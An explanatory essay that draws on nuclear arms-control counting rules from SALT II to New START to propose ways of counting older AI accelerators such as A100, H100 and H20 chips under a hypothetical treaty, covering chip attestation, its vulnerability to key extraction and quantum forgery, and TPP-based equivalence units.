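# Arms-control counting rules for items that cannot be individually verified, and their use for older AI accelerators

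## What a counting rule is, and which AI chips raise the question

In arms control, a counting rule is an agreed method for converting what states can observe or declare into a number that counts against a limit. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow needed such rules because satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. By the 1970s a single missile could carry several, each aimed at its own target. A cap on warheads would have relied on each side to report its own number honestly, and a cap on silos alone would have let both sides put more warheads in each silo.

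Negotiators got round this by agreeing in advance what each visible object would count as. If both sides accept that every missile of a certain type counts as ten warheads, then fifty such missiles count as five hundred, and nobody has to open one. The total is partly a convention, and the count may be wrong for any single missile. According to *New START Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, New START, the last of these treaties, counted each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons as one warhead, whether it carried bombs or cruise missiles. A bomber can carry many. For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually on board. Its ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads therefore applied to the sum of real warheads on missiles and notional ones on bombers.

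The choice of rule determines which side bears the error. If the agreed number is too high, the owner loses room under the limit that it has not actually used. If the number is too low, the other side has to worry about breakout, in which the owner quickly exceeds the limit using capacity that the rule left uncounted or undercounted.

Capping AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, presents a related difficulty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such an agreement should track chips rather than look for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, hidden sites may be hard to find, and the chip supply chain has few companies. Recent chips can help with tracking because they can identify themselves remotely using cryptography. Older chips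 either cannot do this or use a key that an adversary may one day recover.

One answer would be a legacy tier, meaning a closed list of older chips, drawn up once and given its own ceiling. No treaty contains one, and no official proposal for one is known, so applying warhead rules to chips relies on analogy and may fail where chips differ from missiles. In a hypothetical test case, a state declares a million chips, made up of 300,000 A100s, 500,000 H100s and 200,000 H20s. The A100 and H100 are successive generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, and the H20 is a weaker relative of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

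### From SALT II to the end of New START

Most of the history comes from four treaties. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped missile launchers and bombers and set a lower ceiling on those with multiple warheads, but the United States never ratified it. START I, signed in 1991, also capped warheads, which it counted by attributing a fixed number to each type of missile. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut further but never entered into force. New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. The two governments extended it once, in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

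Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the limits ended, and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and that June the United States listed its countermeasures, which included withholding its twice-yearly data and its notifications about the status and location of its forces. Russia's defence ministry promised to stay within the ceilings, as NTI records. For three years, the limit of 1,550 remained in place while neither state had inspectors on the other's bases or a regular exchange of figures.

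Nothing has replaced the treaty. Before it lapsed, Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China. The Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but gave no numbers. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) confirms that the statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals.

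Russian officials played down the prospects for talks within days. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that a formal arms-control dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the summit, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risk were planned yet, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported.

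*From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a modest step in which the United States, Russia and China would voluntarily promise to keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It draws on the scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. The proposal limits missiles and bombers but not warheads, so counting would return to objects that a satellite has some chance of seeing.

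Arms control limits do not always come with inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties checked compliance, and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s, and only two, including New START, from the 2010s. A cap on chips negotiated in the present climate might well have to work with little access for inspectors, which would make any built-in means of identifying the chips more important.

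### How a chip shows what it is

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and what firmware it runs. The chip signs with a private key built into it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An owner can publish the public key safely because no ordinary computer can work out the private key from it in any useful time.

The best public account of how NVIDIA does this is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. NVIDIA documents little of the system, so the team reconstructed it from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's software, and traffic they intercepted between the software and an H100. They inferred some internal details, but they extracted the certificates and reports themselves.

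In the factory, NVIDIA first burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one small security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.

When the chip starts up, it runs unalterable boot code that loads and authenticates the firmware. The chip then derives a second key pair, the Attestation Key, from its fused secret and measurements (cryptographic hashes) of that firmware, so a chip running altered firmware ends up with a different Attestation Key. The identity key signs a certificate for the new public key.

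To check the chip, a verifier first requests five certificates. They cover the Attestation Key, the device, NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the chip model, and NVIDIA's root authority, on which the other four depend. Two come from the chip and three from the driver software. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one. It checks each signature up to the root and queries an NVIDIA online service to see whether any certificate has been withdrawn.

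The verifier then requests the attestation report, which the chip signs with its private Attestation Key. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If any hash does not match, it concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

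NVIDIA designed all this for a customer who rents a chip in someone else's data centre and wants to keep the operator from reading the data. Under a treaty, the verifier is a foreign government or an inspectorate, the party under suspicion owns the chip outright, and the online services belong to an American company that a Chinese or Russian verifier might not want to rely on.

The protected mode did not support several GPUs working together on the eight-H100 machine Gu and colleagues used, so they could test only one GPU at a time. A state that trains large models on its H100s would have had to leave the mode off for that work, at least on systems of that date.

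### How the proof becomes forgeable

An adversary can recover an attestation signing key by extracting it from the hardware or by calculating it from the public key. The adversary can then forge an attestation by producing the same signature on another machine. The signature still passes the verifier's check, and nothing in the report reveals the substitution.

Scher and Thiergart regard the private key as the main security problem for any scheme in which chips report their own location, since anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. They assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state. NVIDIA designed the H100 to resist weaker attackers. Gu and colleagues report that its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe its insides, which they call technically challenging and likely to ruin the silicon. Excluding them is reasonable when the potential attacker is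 a cloud operator running a customer's job. But a state with laboratories, years to work and half a million H100s could ruin many chips while learning how to extract a key.

Damage to the chip does affect whether a state gains from cheating, though. Each chip has its own key, so a state that destroys a chip to extract its key can still produce that chip's signature but gains no hidden computing power. It gains only if the chip still works and can be used elsewhere while a stand-in responds in its place.

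A large quantum computer could derive the H100's private identity key from its public key without access to the chip. The key is an elliptic-curve key, and an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994 breaks keys of this kind. Nobody has built a quantum computer near the necessary size. Official bodies have mostly set deadlines for abandoning the vulnerable algorithms and have not tried to predict when such a machine will exist. In a draft transition plan of November 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed to disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. Experts' estimates of the hardware required have been falling. Craig Gidney of Google calculated in May 2025 that fewer than a million error-prone qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key, another common kind, in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million.

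The 2035 date for the quantum threat is a planning margin, not a forecast. An A100 built in 2020 will be fifteen years old by then and may already have been scrapped, but the threat could arrive earlier. A state that had a quantum computer capable of posing the threat early would have strong reason to keep it secret.

How the verifier keeps its records would also affect how fast the damage spreads. If it accepts any chip whose certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root, an adversary who recovers the root key can invent as many genuine-looking chips as it likes. A closed list prevents this, provided the verifier has stored the public key of every chip on it, because any unlisted key fails. The adversary must then recover the listed keys one at a time. At Gidney's rate of up to a week per key, used here as a rough stand-in for elliptic-curve keys, 500,000 H100s would occupy one machine for more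 than nine thousand years. Later machines would be much faster, and a cheat might need only some of the keys. Even so, verification of chips the parties have already listed need not collapse suddenly in the early years of quantum forgery.

Reports that a verifier collected and stored before the keys became recoverable still show what a chip was on the day it signed. A state and its counterpart would therefore do better to draw up the register of H100s while the signatures can still be trusted.

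### Sorting the chips

NVIDIA's GPU attestation of this kind starts with the Hopper generation, which Gu and colleagues describe as the first commercial system for confidential computing on GPUs. The A100 is from the earlier Ampere generation, so a remote verifier has nothing to check on it in this way. The H100 is a Hopper chip and has keys that a quantum computer could recover. The H20 is also a Hopper chip and presumably has the same machinery, but the detailed tests were done on the H100, so NVIDIA or an independent laboratory would need to confirm this for a treaty.

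Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also supports attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a signed report from the B200 that can be traced back to the manufacturer's root of trust. They work for Confidential.ai, and their study measures speed and assumes the security works. They found that the protected mode reduces throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent when a well-configured system runs a model and by 10 to 13 per cent when eight chips train one, which a state might consider a real drawback of staying verifiable. Attestation does not make the B200's key quantum-resistant, so unless NVIDIA documents a quantum-resistant key for Blackwell, the cautious choice is to class the B200 with the H100.

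| Class of chip | NVIDIA chips | Number in the invented declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Never had attestation | A100 | 300,000 |
| Forgeable key | H100; H20 (presumed); B200 unless NVIDIA shows otherwise | 700,000 |
| Quantum-resistant key | None of the chips above | 0 |

The third row may gain entries as new designs appear. Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security core, is backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA and added quantum-resistant signatures in its second version. An available design is still some way from a shipped accelerator, so treaty rules should be based on the chip itself.

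Other makers' chips need the same examination, one by one. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for two other families of accelerator, IPUs and NPUs, which shows that the idea is not peculiar to NVIDIA but does not settle which class a particular AMD, Google or Huawei chip belongs in. That depends on whether the chip has a fused identity key and which signature algorithm the key uses. If a maker will not disclose these facts, the sensible default is to place the chip in the weaker class, because wrongly placing it there causes the owner some inconvenience, while wrongly placing it in the stronger class could allow chips to be hidden.

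The classes sort chips by algorithm, but a quantum-resistant key is no safer than an ordinary one from somebody who can read it out of the silicon. If a laboratory found a cheap way to extract keys that left the chips working, a state's newest accelerators could suddenly fall into the forgeable class.

### What forgery takes away

A verifier may want to know whether a declared chip is still where its owner said it would be (presence), whether the object is the listed chip or at least the listed model (identity), and what the chip is computing (use). Attestation helps with each to a different degree, so the lack of attestation also affects each differently.

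The signature directly supports a chip's identity. If the keys are sound, a verifier in Geneva who receives a valid report knows that a particular H100 exists, is switched on, and runs known firmware. If the keys can be forged, the verifier knows only that somebody holds the key. In that case, 500,000 valid reports could come from 500,000 H100s in the declared halls, or from a few servers that hold the keys while the chips themselves train a model in another province.

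The report doesn't show where a chip is, so verifying its presence at a site takes further evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe how a chip could support a claim about its location. Servers around the world send it messages and time its replies, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The method reveals only a general area, which a state may prefer. They expect it to need newly made chips or a second processor fitted beside an old one. Even then, the timing locates only the machine that holds the key, so a forger who moves the chip but leaves the key in the declared building will pass.

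An inspector in the room, by contrast, can count the boards regardless of what has happened to the keys. New START offers a modest precedent for counting without seeing everything. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, and the owner could hide the warheads as long as each had its own cover. Inspectors cannot see what happens between visits, so Scher and Thiergart propose that they leave security cameras behind, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave the building.

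The 64 records in the attestation report describe firmware and configuration, but not the job the chip is running. Sound attestation can support further checks, for instance by showing that a chip runs only software both sides have approved, but a forged report cannot provide that support. Other methods depend less on attestation. A verifier might re-run samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, although Scher and Thiergart say such a data centre would be hard to set up.

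The method they find especially promising is to limit the wiring between groups of chips. Engineers would leave fast connections inside a group of, say, 128 chips, but restrict traffic in and out so severely that the group could answer text queries but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This requires physical access and monitoring, but not seeing the owner's code. It would work on an A100 as well as on a B200.

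Fitting old chips with new keys could eventually make a legacy tier unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure processors in enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering. In 2024 they judged that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would move them out of the weaker classes one rack at a time. However, the new key would authenticate the enclosure rather than the chip, so somebody would have to be present at the fitting to confirm that an H100 went inside. With a million chips to fit, the old ones would still need their own counting rule until the work was finished.

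## Attribution: giving every item of a type the same number

Attribution means assigning a fixed number to every item of a type, whatever an individual item holds. Seven years after START I took effect, each side could keep no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and no more than 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. The State Department's text of the *START Treaty* uses that word throughout Articles II and III because neither government was promising to have only 6,000 real warheads on its weapons. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a commentary by American officials available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains the choice and calls the warhead "a unit of account". The drafters referred to the physical object as a reentry vehicle, meaning the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

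The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the count in three steps. Each party first counted the other's missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, and could do much of this by satellite. It then assumed that every working launcher held a missile. Finally, it multiplied the launchers of each type by the number listed for that type in an agreed database, the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding.

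The numbers for each type appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992), and the Federation of American Scientists (1991) published the forces that the two sides declared for September 1990. Multiplying them gives results like these:

| Missile | Warheads attributed to each | Deployed | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, silo) | 3 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Peacekeeper (US, silo) | 10 | 50 | 500 |
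| Trident II (US, submarine) | 8 | 96 | 768 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, silo) | 10 | 308 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, silo) | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| SS-25 (Soviet, mobile) | 1 | 288 | 288 |

The total across all types, including bombers, was 10,563 warheads for the United States and 10,271 for the Soviet Union. The SS-18 accounted for 30% of the Soviet total.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, signing the database did not commit either side to accepting the other's missile totals, which it could challenge later. The number of warheads attributed to each type of missile, however, was settled, and most of these numbers dated from a summit in Washington in December 1987. A party could therefore dispute whether there were 308 SS-18s or 320, but not that each counted as ten warheads.

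### The empty silo and the new missile

Article III stated that each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one missile. If a crew took a missile out for maintenance, the silo still counted as full. To avoid counting the same missile twice, the treaty treated the removed missile as if it were still inside, provided it stayed at its base. An owner could not lower its total by claiming that a silo was empty, and the other side did not have to check such claims.

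The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) lists some odd results of the rule. After the United States retired the Peacekeeper, its empty silos continued to count as deployed. So did 96 launch tubes on four submarines that the US Navy had converted to another role, although those tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. Two missiles could lie side by side in a storage bunker, with one counted as deployed and the other not. State Department figures for January 2009 still include 96 launchers for the old Trident I missile, probably the converted tubes, with six warheads attributed to each, or 576 in total. The United States was using up almost a tenth of its allowance on warheads that did not exist, but nobody could evade the rule by moving missiles around.

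Negotiators could not set a number in advance for missile types that did not yet exist, so they agreed on a rule for deriving one. Each missile of a new type would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which any missile of that type had been flight-tested. A missile that carries several warheads has a small final stage that turns and releases them one at a time. In a test, this stage could go through the same motions without releasing anything, and under Article III each simulated release added one to the total. A missile that released six reentry vehicles and simulated four more releases would therefore have counted as ten. Releasing decoys did not add to the total, as long as the procedure looked different from the one for reentry vehicles.

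A state could still test a large missile with only a few warheads and add the rest in a crisis. To prevent this, the drafters set a minimum based on the missile's size. Throw-weight is roughly the load that a missile can send toward its target. If T is a new missile's throw-weight and m is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, the attributed number could not be lower than

0.4 × T ÷ m, rounded down.

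The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, equal to 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four even if it has only ever flown with one. Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles and the rest to fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. The Soviet side insisted on 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient, and a figure of 50 per cent would have overcounted their reentry vehicles. The formula covered new missiles whose front section followed an existing design. For a front section of a fundamentally new design, the flight-test figure would apply until a joint commission decided whether to use the formula, and neither side could have more than two such types.

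### What kept the number true

An attributed number is useful only if missiles do not carry more warheads than it allows. Article V of START I forbade either party to flight-test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it, or to raise that number later. It also banned missiles with more than ten reentry vehicles. Much of the limit's effect came from the ban on testing, since commanders are unlikely to rely in war on an arrangement of warheads that has never been flown. Tests are also hard to hide. The treaty obliged each side to broadcast the measurements its missiles made in flight and to hand over the recordings, and it allowed encryption or its equivalent on only a few flights a year. Inspectors could examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carried more than its attributed number.

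These checks were meant only to show that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. A missile could carry fewer, but it still counted at the full number. A state could also reduce the number attributed to some existing types, within limits.

The Soviet SS-11 was an exception. It counted as one warhead, although some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, because the three could not be aimed at separate targets. The parties also agreed not to test it with more than three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* describes it as the only missile of its kind on either side. The exception did not cover future designs, so a new missile with three such reentry vehicles would have counted as three warheads. Negotiators were willing to count by military effect instead of physical number for one ageing system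 whose numbers could not grow much.

The same document covers whose tests count. Britain buys the Trident II from the United States and could test it with as many warheads as it liked. American negotiators held that a British launch from a British submarine would not change the number of warheads attributed to each American Trident, but that any missile launched from American soil would count as American.

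### The discount for bombers

The rules for bombers were much more lenient. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, but the treaty let the United States equip each of them for up to twenty. They therefore counted as 1,500 warheads and could have carried 3,000. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each but could be equipped for up to sixteen, so they counted as 1,440 and could have carried 2,880. The American commentary describes the potential uncounted warheads, 1,500 on the American side and 1,440 on the Soviet side, as roughly comparable.

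Soviet negotiators worried about this gap, and the compromise was to end the discount above those thresholds. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. A B-52G beyond the first 150 would count as twelve. Some B-52Hs could carry twelve and others twenty, but the United States had declared them as a single variant, so every B-52H beyond the threshold would count as twenty. In September 1990 the United States declared 189 cruise-missile bombers that counted as 1,968 warheads. That total equals 150 aircraft at ten plus 39 at twelve, so the United States had evidently put its B-52Gs in the group without the discount.

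Every other nuclear-armed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The 95 American B-1 bombers therefore added 95 to the total. *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, a 1992 magazine chart by Mehuron, credited the same aircraft with 1,520 weapons.

The discount left the United States room for more warheads on its other weapons. In January 2005 it reported 5,966 attributed warheads, 34 below the ceiling, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005). That total included 95 cruise-missile bombers counted at ten warheads each. If they had been counted at the permitted maximum of twenty, the total would have been 6,916, and the United States would have had to cut more than 900 warheads elsewhere.

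The bomber number reflected a judgement about danger as well as quantity. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back, so both governments had less reason to fear a surprise attack by bombers than by missiles. An arms-control advocate quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) traces American efforts to win favourable treatment for bombers back about forty years. When a counting rule includes a judgement about danger, readers cannot treat the total as an estimate of how many weapons exist.

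### New START and its critics

New START dropped attribution for missiles and counted the warheads actually on board. Each missile could have its own number, which might change over time, and inspectors compared a missile of their choosing with the owner's list. This addressed the main complaint against START I, that its total could be far from the real one. But the method relied on access, and once inspections stopped, each government had to trust the other's figures.

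Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who opened one would have found nothing to count. The negotiators needed what the Congressional Research Service calls an arbitrary number, and they chose one warhead per bomber, the lowest number that still included the aircraft in the count.

Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated how many weapons the treaty could miss by counting each bomber as one warhead. The United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, each able to carry 20 weapons, and 16 B-2s, each able to carry 16. These 60 aircraft could carry 1,136 weapons but counted as 60 warheads. If the United States also put a single warhead on each of its 450 land-based and 336 submarine-launched missiles, it would have 1,922 warheads ready for use, far above the ceiling of 1,550, but the treaty would count 846. Ford, a former State Department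 official, did not think this very dangerous, but he objected to the White House advertising the treaty as a cut of a third.

The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* was harsher, calling the rule much more permissive than the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which it said had counted every warhead stored at a bomber base. The comparison is weak because the Moscow Treaty contained no counting rules, and the Congressional Research Service reports that each side chose its own. The United States counted weapons stored near its bombers, but Russia did not count those stored near its own.

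The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to these criticisms at the time, explaining that the United States had wanted to count the real warheads at bomber bases, but Russia refused, and they compromised on counting one warhead per bomber. Because the bombers stood empty, this overstated what they carried. Satellites could still count the aircraft, and the United States had more of them than Russia, so any advantage was likely to be American. The Center makes a fair case that the rule was harmless in peacetime. It does less to answer the worry about breakout, since a state could load its bombers without changing its declared total. That gap was tolerable because bombers are slow, and a counting rule cannot provide the same safeguard for items that are not.

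### A number for each chip

Attribution is in one respect easier to apply to AI chips than to missiles. Two H100s of the same version have the same circuits and maximum speed, while two Minuteman IIIs may carry different numbers of warheads. An inspector who knows the type of chip therefore knows the hardware, but is still uncertain about what the owner does with it, which depends on software, memory, and how many chips work together.

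Separating agreed factors from disputed quantities would also work well for AI accelerators. Two governments could permanently agree on how much each A100 counts for while still disputing whether a particular data hall holds 40,000 of them.

The "considered to contain" rule would transfer less well. H100s for large-scale work mostly sit eight to a server, so a treaty could count every such server as holding eight chips, even if some were away for repair. The state with a million declared chips would have about 125,000 servers to account for, and inspectors would not have to open them. But counting silos worked because a silo is far harder to build in secret than the missile that goes into it. A server chassis is cheaper and easier to obtain than the chips inside it, so a state could leave the servers in place and install their chips elsewhere. The rule would stop an owner from understating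 what is in a declared hall, but it would not reveal chips outside it.

The harder problem is choosing a unit. US export controls already use one, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The H100 version for eight-chip servers is rated at 989 trillion, which gives 15,824. The commonly reported figure for the H20 is 148 trillion, which gives 2,368. Marketing material often shows speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, but the export rules don't count this speedup.

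Dividing each figure by the H100's gives the number of H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100. For the hypothetical state, the count comes out as follows:

| Type | Declared chips | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300,000 | 4,992 | 0.315 | 94,641 |
| H100 | 500,000 | 15,824 | 1 | 500,000 |
| H20 | 200,000 | 2,368 | 0.150 | 29,929 |
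| All | 1,000,000 | | | 624,570 |

The million chips count as about 625,000 H100s. TPP suits a treaty because it is a property of the chip's design, so the verifier does not have to run the chip or trust the owner's description of what it is used for. It also tracks fairly closely how much a chip adds to training a large model, because training is mostly arithmetic.

Counting by other properties gives very different totals. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, largely determines how fast it can generate text, because the chip must read much of the model to produce each word or part of a word. Interconnect speed determines how well neighbouring chips work together. Power has the advantage that outsiders can partly observe it from substations and cooling equipment.

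| Unit | A100 | H100 | H20 | Fleet total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 625,000 |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 400 | 786,000 |
| Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 900 | 900,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.04 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 921,000 |
| One per chip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are for the server versions of the H100 and the larger-memory A100. Most of the variation comes from the H20. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, so the 200,000 H20s make up less than 5 per cent of the fleet's total TPP and a quarter of its total memory bandwidth.

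NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under export rules that restricted some chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. The H20's TPP was 2,368. Its designers reduced the property that the rule measured and kept the others. In April 2025 the American government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, but it agreed to let sales resume that summer. A closed list of old chips protects a treaty against future designs of this sort, because nobody can add them to the list, but not against the H20, which would already be on it.

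Arms-control negotiators knew that the choice of unit could decide which side was ahead. In September 1990 the Soviet Union and the United States had nearly equal numbers of attributed warheads, but Soviet missiles had a combined throw-weight of 6,626 tonnes, against 2,361 for American missiles. START I also limited throw-weight to 3,600 tonnes, which forced the Soviet Union to cut its total by 46 per cent and required no cut from the United States. The same dispute would arise over chips, since a state with many H20s would prefer to count TPP, while its rival would prefer to count memory bandwidth.

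It is probably better to follow START I and use two units, with TPP for the main count and a second limit on total memory bandwidth. A single blended unit would need weights, and the parties would have no obvious way to settle arguments about them. Interconnect is a poor unit for the count because owners can link servers through other networks, and a verifier can restrict those links directly. Power is also a poor unit because owners can run chips below their rated power, and an A100 uses 57 per cent of an H100's power for less than a third of its arithmetic. Power is still useful as a check. At full load the declared chips would draw 550 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the declared halls drew a small fraction of that for months, the other side would have good reason to ask where the chips were.

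### Shown performance, hidden capacity and better software

START I set the number for a new type of missile by the best performance any missile of that type had shown. A treaty on chips could likewise count every H100 at the highest speed anyone had demonstrated on one. This would add little for arithmetic speed, because a chip running at its standard clock rate cannot exceed its theoretical peak, so the published peak is already higher than any test result at that rate.

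Demonstrated performance on useful work, such as the words per second that a chip generates from a given model, would be more informative but much less suitable for a treaty. The flight-test rule worked because each side could watch the other's tests and receive the recordings. A benchmark run in a data hall leaves nothing for outsiders to detect. A state whose engineers found a way to get twice as much out of the H20 would have every reason to keep it secret, and the count would depend on which companies chose to publish. The parties would also have to decide whose results mattered, for example whether a record set by an American laboratory on an H100 should raise the Chinese total. The British Trident is a precedent for not counting another country's results, but the two countries' tests were separate events, whereas a software technique published in California can be used in Shenzhen the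 next day.

Published peak figures are therefore the sounder basis, with a minimum borrowed from the 40 per cent rule. NVIDIA is widely understood to make the H20 from the same silicon as the H100, with much of it switched off. Nobody has publicly shown how to switch it back on, and it may well be impossible. If it were possible, 200,000 H20s that count as 29,929 H100-equivalents might be worth several times as many, just as a large missile that had only flown with a few warheads might be able to carry more. A minimum of 40 per cent of the H100's TPP would give each H20 a TPP of about 6,330. The 200,000 H20s would then count as 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the whole fleet as about 675,000.

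That would count 50,000 H100-equivalents against the owner for capacity it may never be able to use. A laboratory acceptable to both sides could examine a handful of H20s and report whether the disabled parts are beyond recovery. The number would be 2,368 if they are and the higher one otherwise. The throw-weight formula had to cover missiles nobody had yet designed, but the H20 is a finished product, so this question needs answering only once.

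Software is more troublesome because it improves without any change to the chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate continued for two years, the fleet that counted as 625,000 H100s at signing could do what would have taken five million at signing, but its number in the database would be the same. START I could forbid a party to put more warheads on a missile than its attributed number because doing so required physical work that tests and inspections might expose, but no treaty could enforce a similar ban on better code.

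If a cap is meant to keep two states' computing power in proportion, most efficiency gains cancel out, because both states can use them on the same chips. If it is meant to keep anyone from training a model above a certain level of capability, a fixed number per chip stops corresponding to that level within a few years.

Some gains also favour one type over another. The H100 can do floating-point arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, which the A100 cannot, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in late 2024 that a leading model could be trained largely in that format. TPP does not reflect this gain because the halved length of the numbers cancels the doubled speed. For this kind of training an A100 is worth about 0.16 of an H100, half its attributed number, so the rule overcounts it at its owner's expense. Operators have also learned to divide the work of answering a query,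 using chips with strong arithmetic to process the question and chips with fast memory, such as the H20, to generate the reply. This makes the H20 worth more than its TPP implies, so the other side bears the risk, as it did with bombers.

The parties could revise the numbers for each type every few years, but each revision would need evidence about software that both states regard as a trade or military secret. It would be simpler to freeze the numbers and lower the ceiling on dates fixed in advance. START I lowered its warhead limit this way, to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. But a falling ceiling could hardly keep pace with software improving at the rate Epoch estimated. To keep the fleet from becoming more capable than it was at signing, the treaty would have to cut it from 625,000 H100-equivalents to about 78,000 within two years, which an owner would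 be very unlikely to accept.

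## Types and distinguishing features

Both sides must agree on an item's type before they can apply an attributed number to it. A closed silo might hold a missile with one warhead or a missile with six, and the chip under a heat sink might be an A100 or one that does three times as much arithmetic. Arms-control negotiators mostly settled such questions in advance by counting all items that looked alike as the most capable type among them. An owner who wanted a lower count for the weaker items had to make them look different.

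### One test decides for the whole type

SALT II (1979) allowed each side a combined 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union still had many single-warhead missiles, which did not count against that limit. Since satellites could not see into a silo, the treaty counted launchers by type, regardless of what each one held. Once a state had developed and tested a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. If any other launcher was found to contain or fire a multiple-warhead missile, the same rule applied to all launchers of its type.

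The treaty sorted missiles in the same way. A type counted as multiple-warhead if it had ever flown with two or more reentry vehicles that could reach separate targets, even if it had also flown with one. The three Soviet silo missiles of this kind, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, had all flown both ways. An SS-18 with a single very large warhead therefore counted toward the ceiling just as an SS-18 with ten did.

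Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote in *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, that the United States insisted on these rules because Soviet crews might otherwise put multiple-warhead missiles into silos declared for single-warhead ones. They thought such a swap would fail anyway, because silos for multiple-warhead missiles looked different and needed different command facilities.

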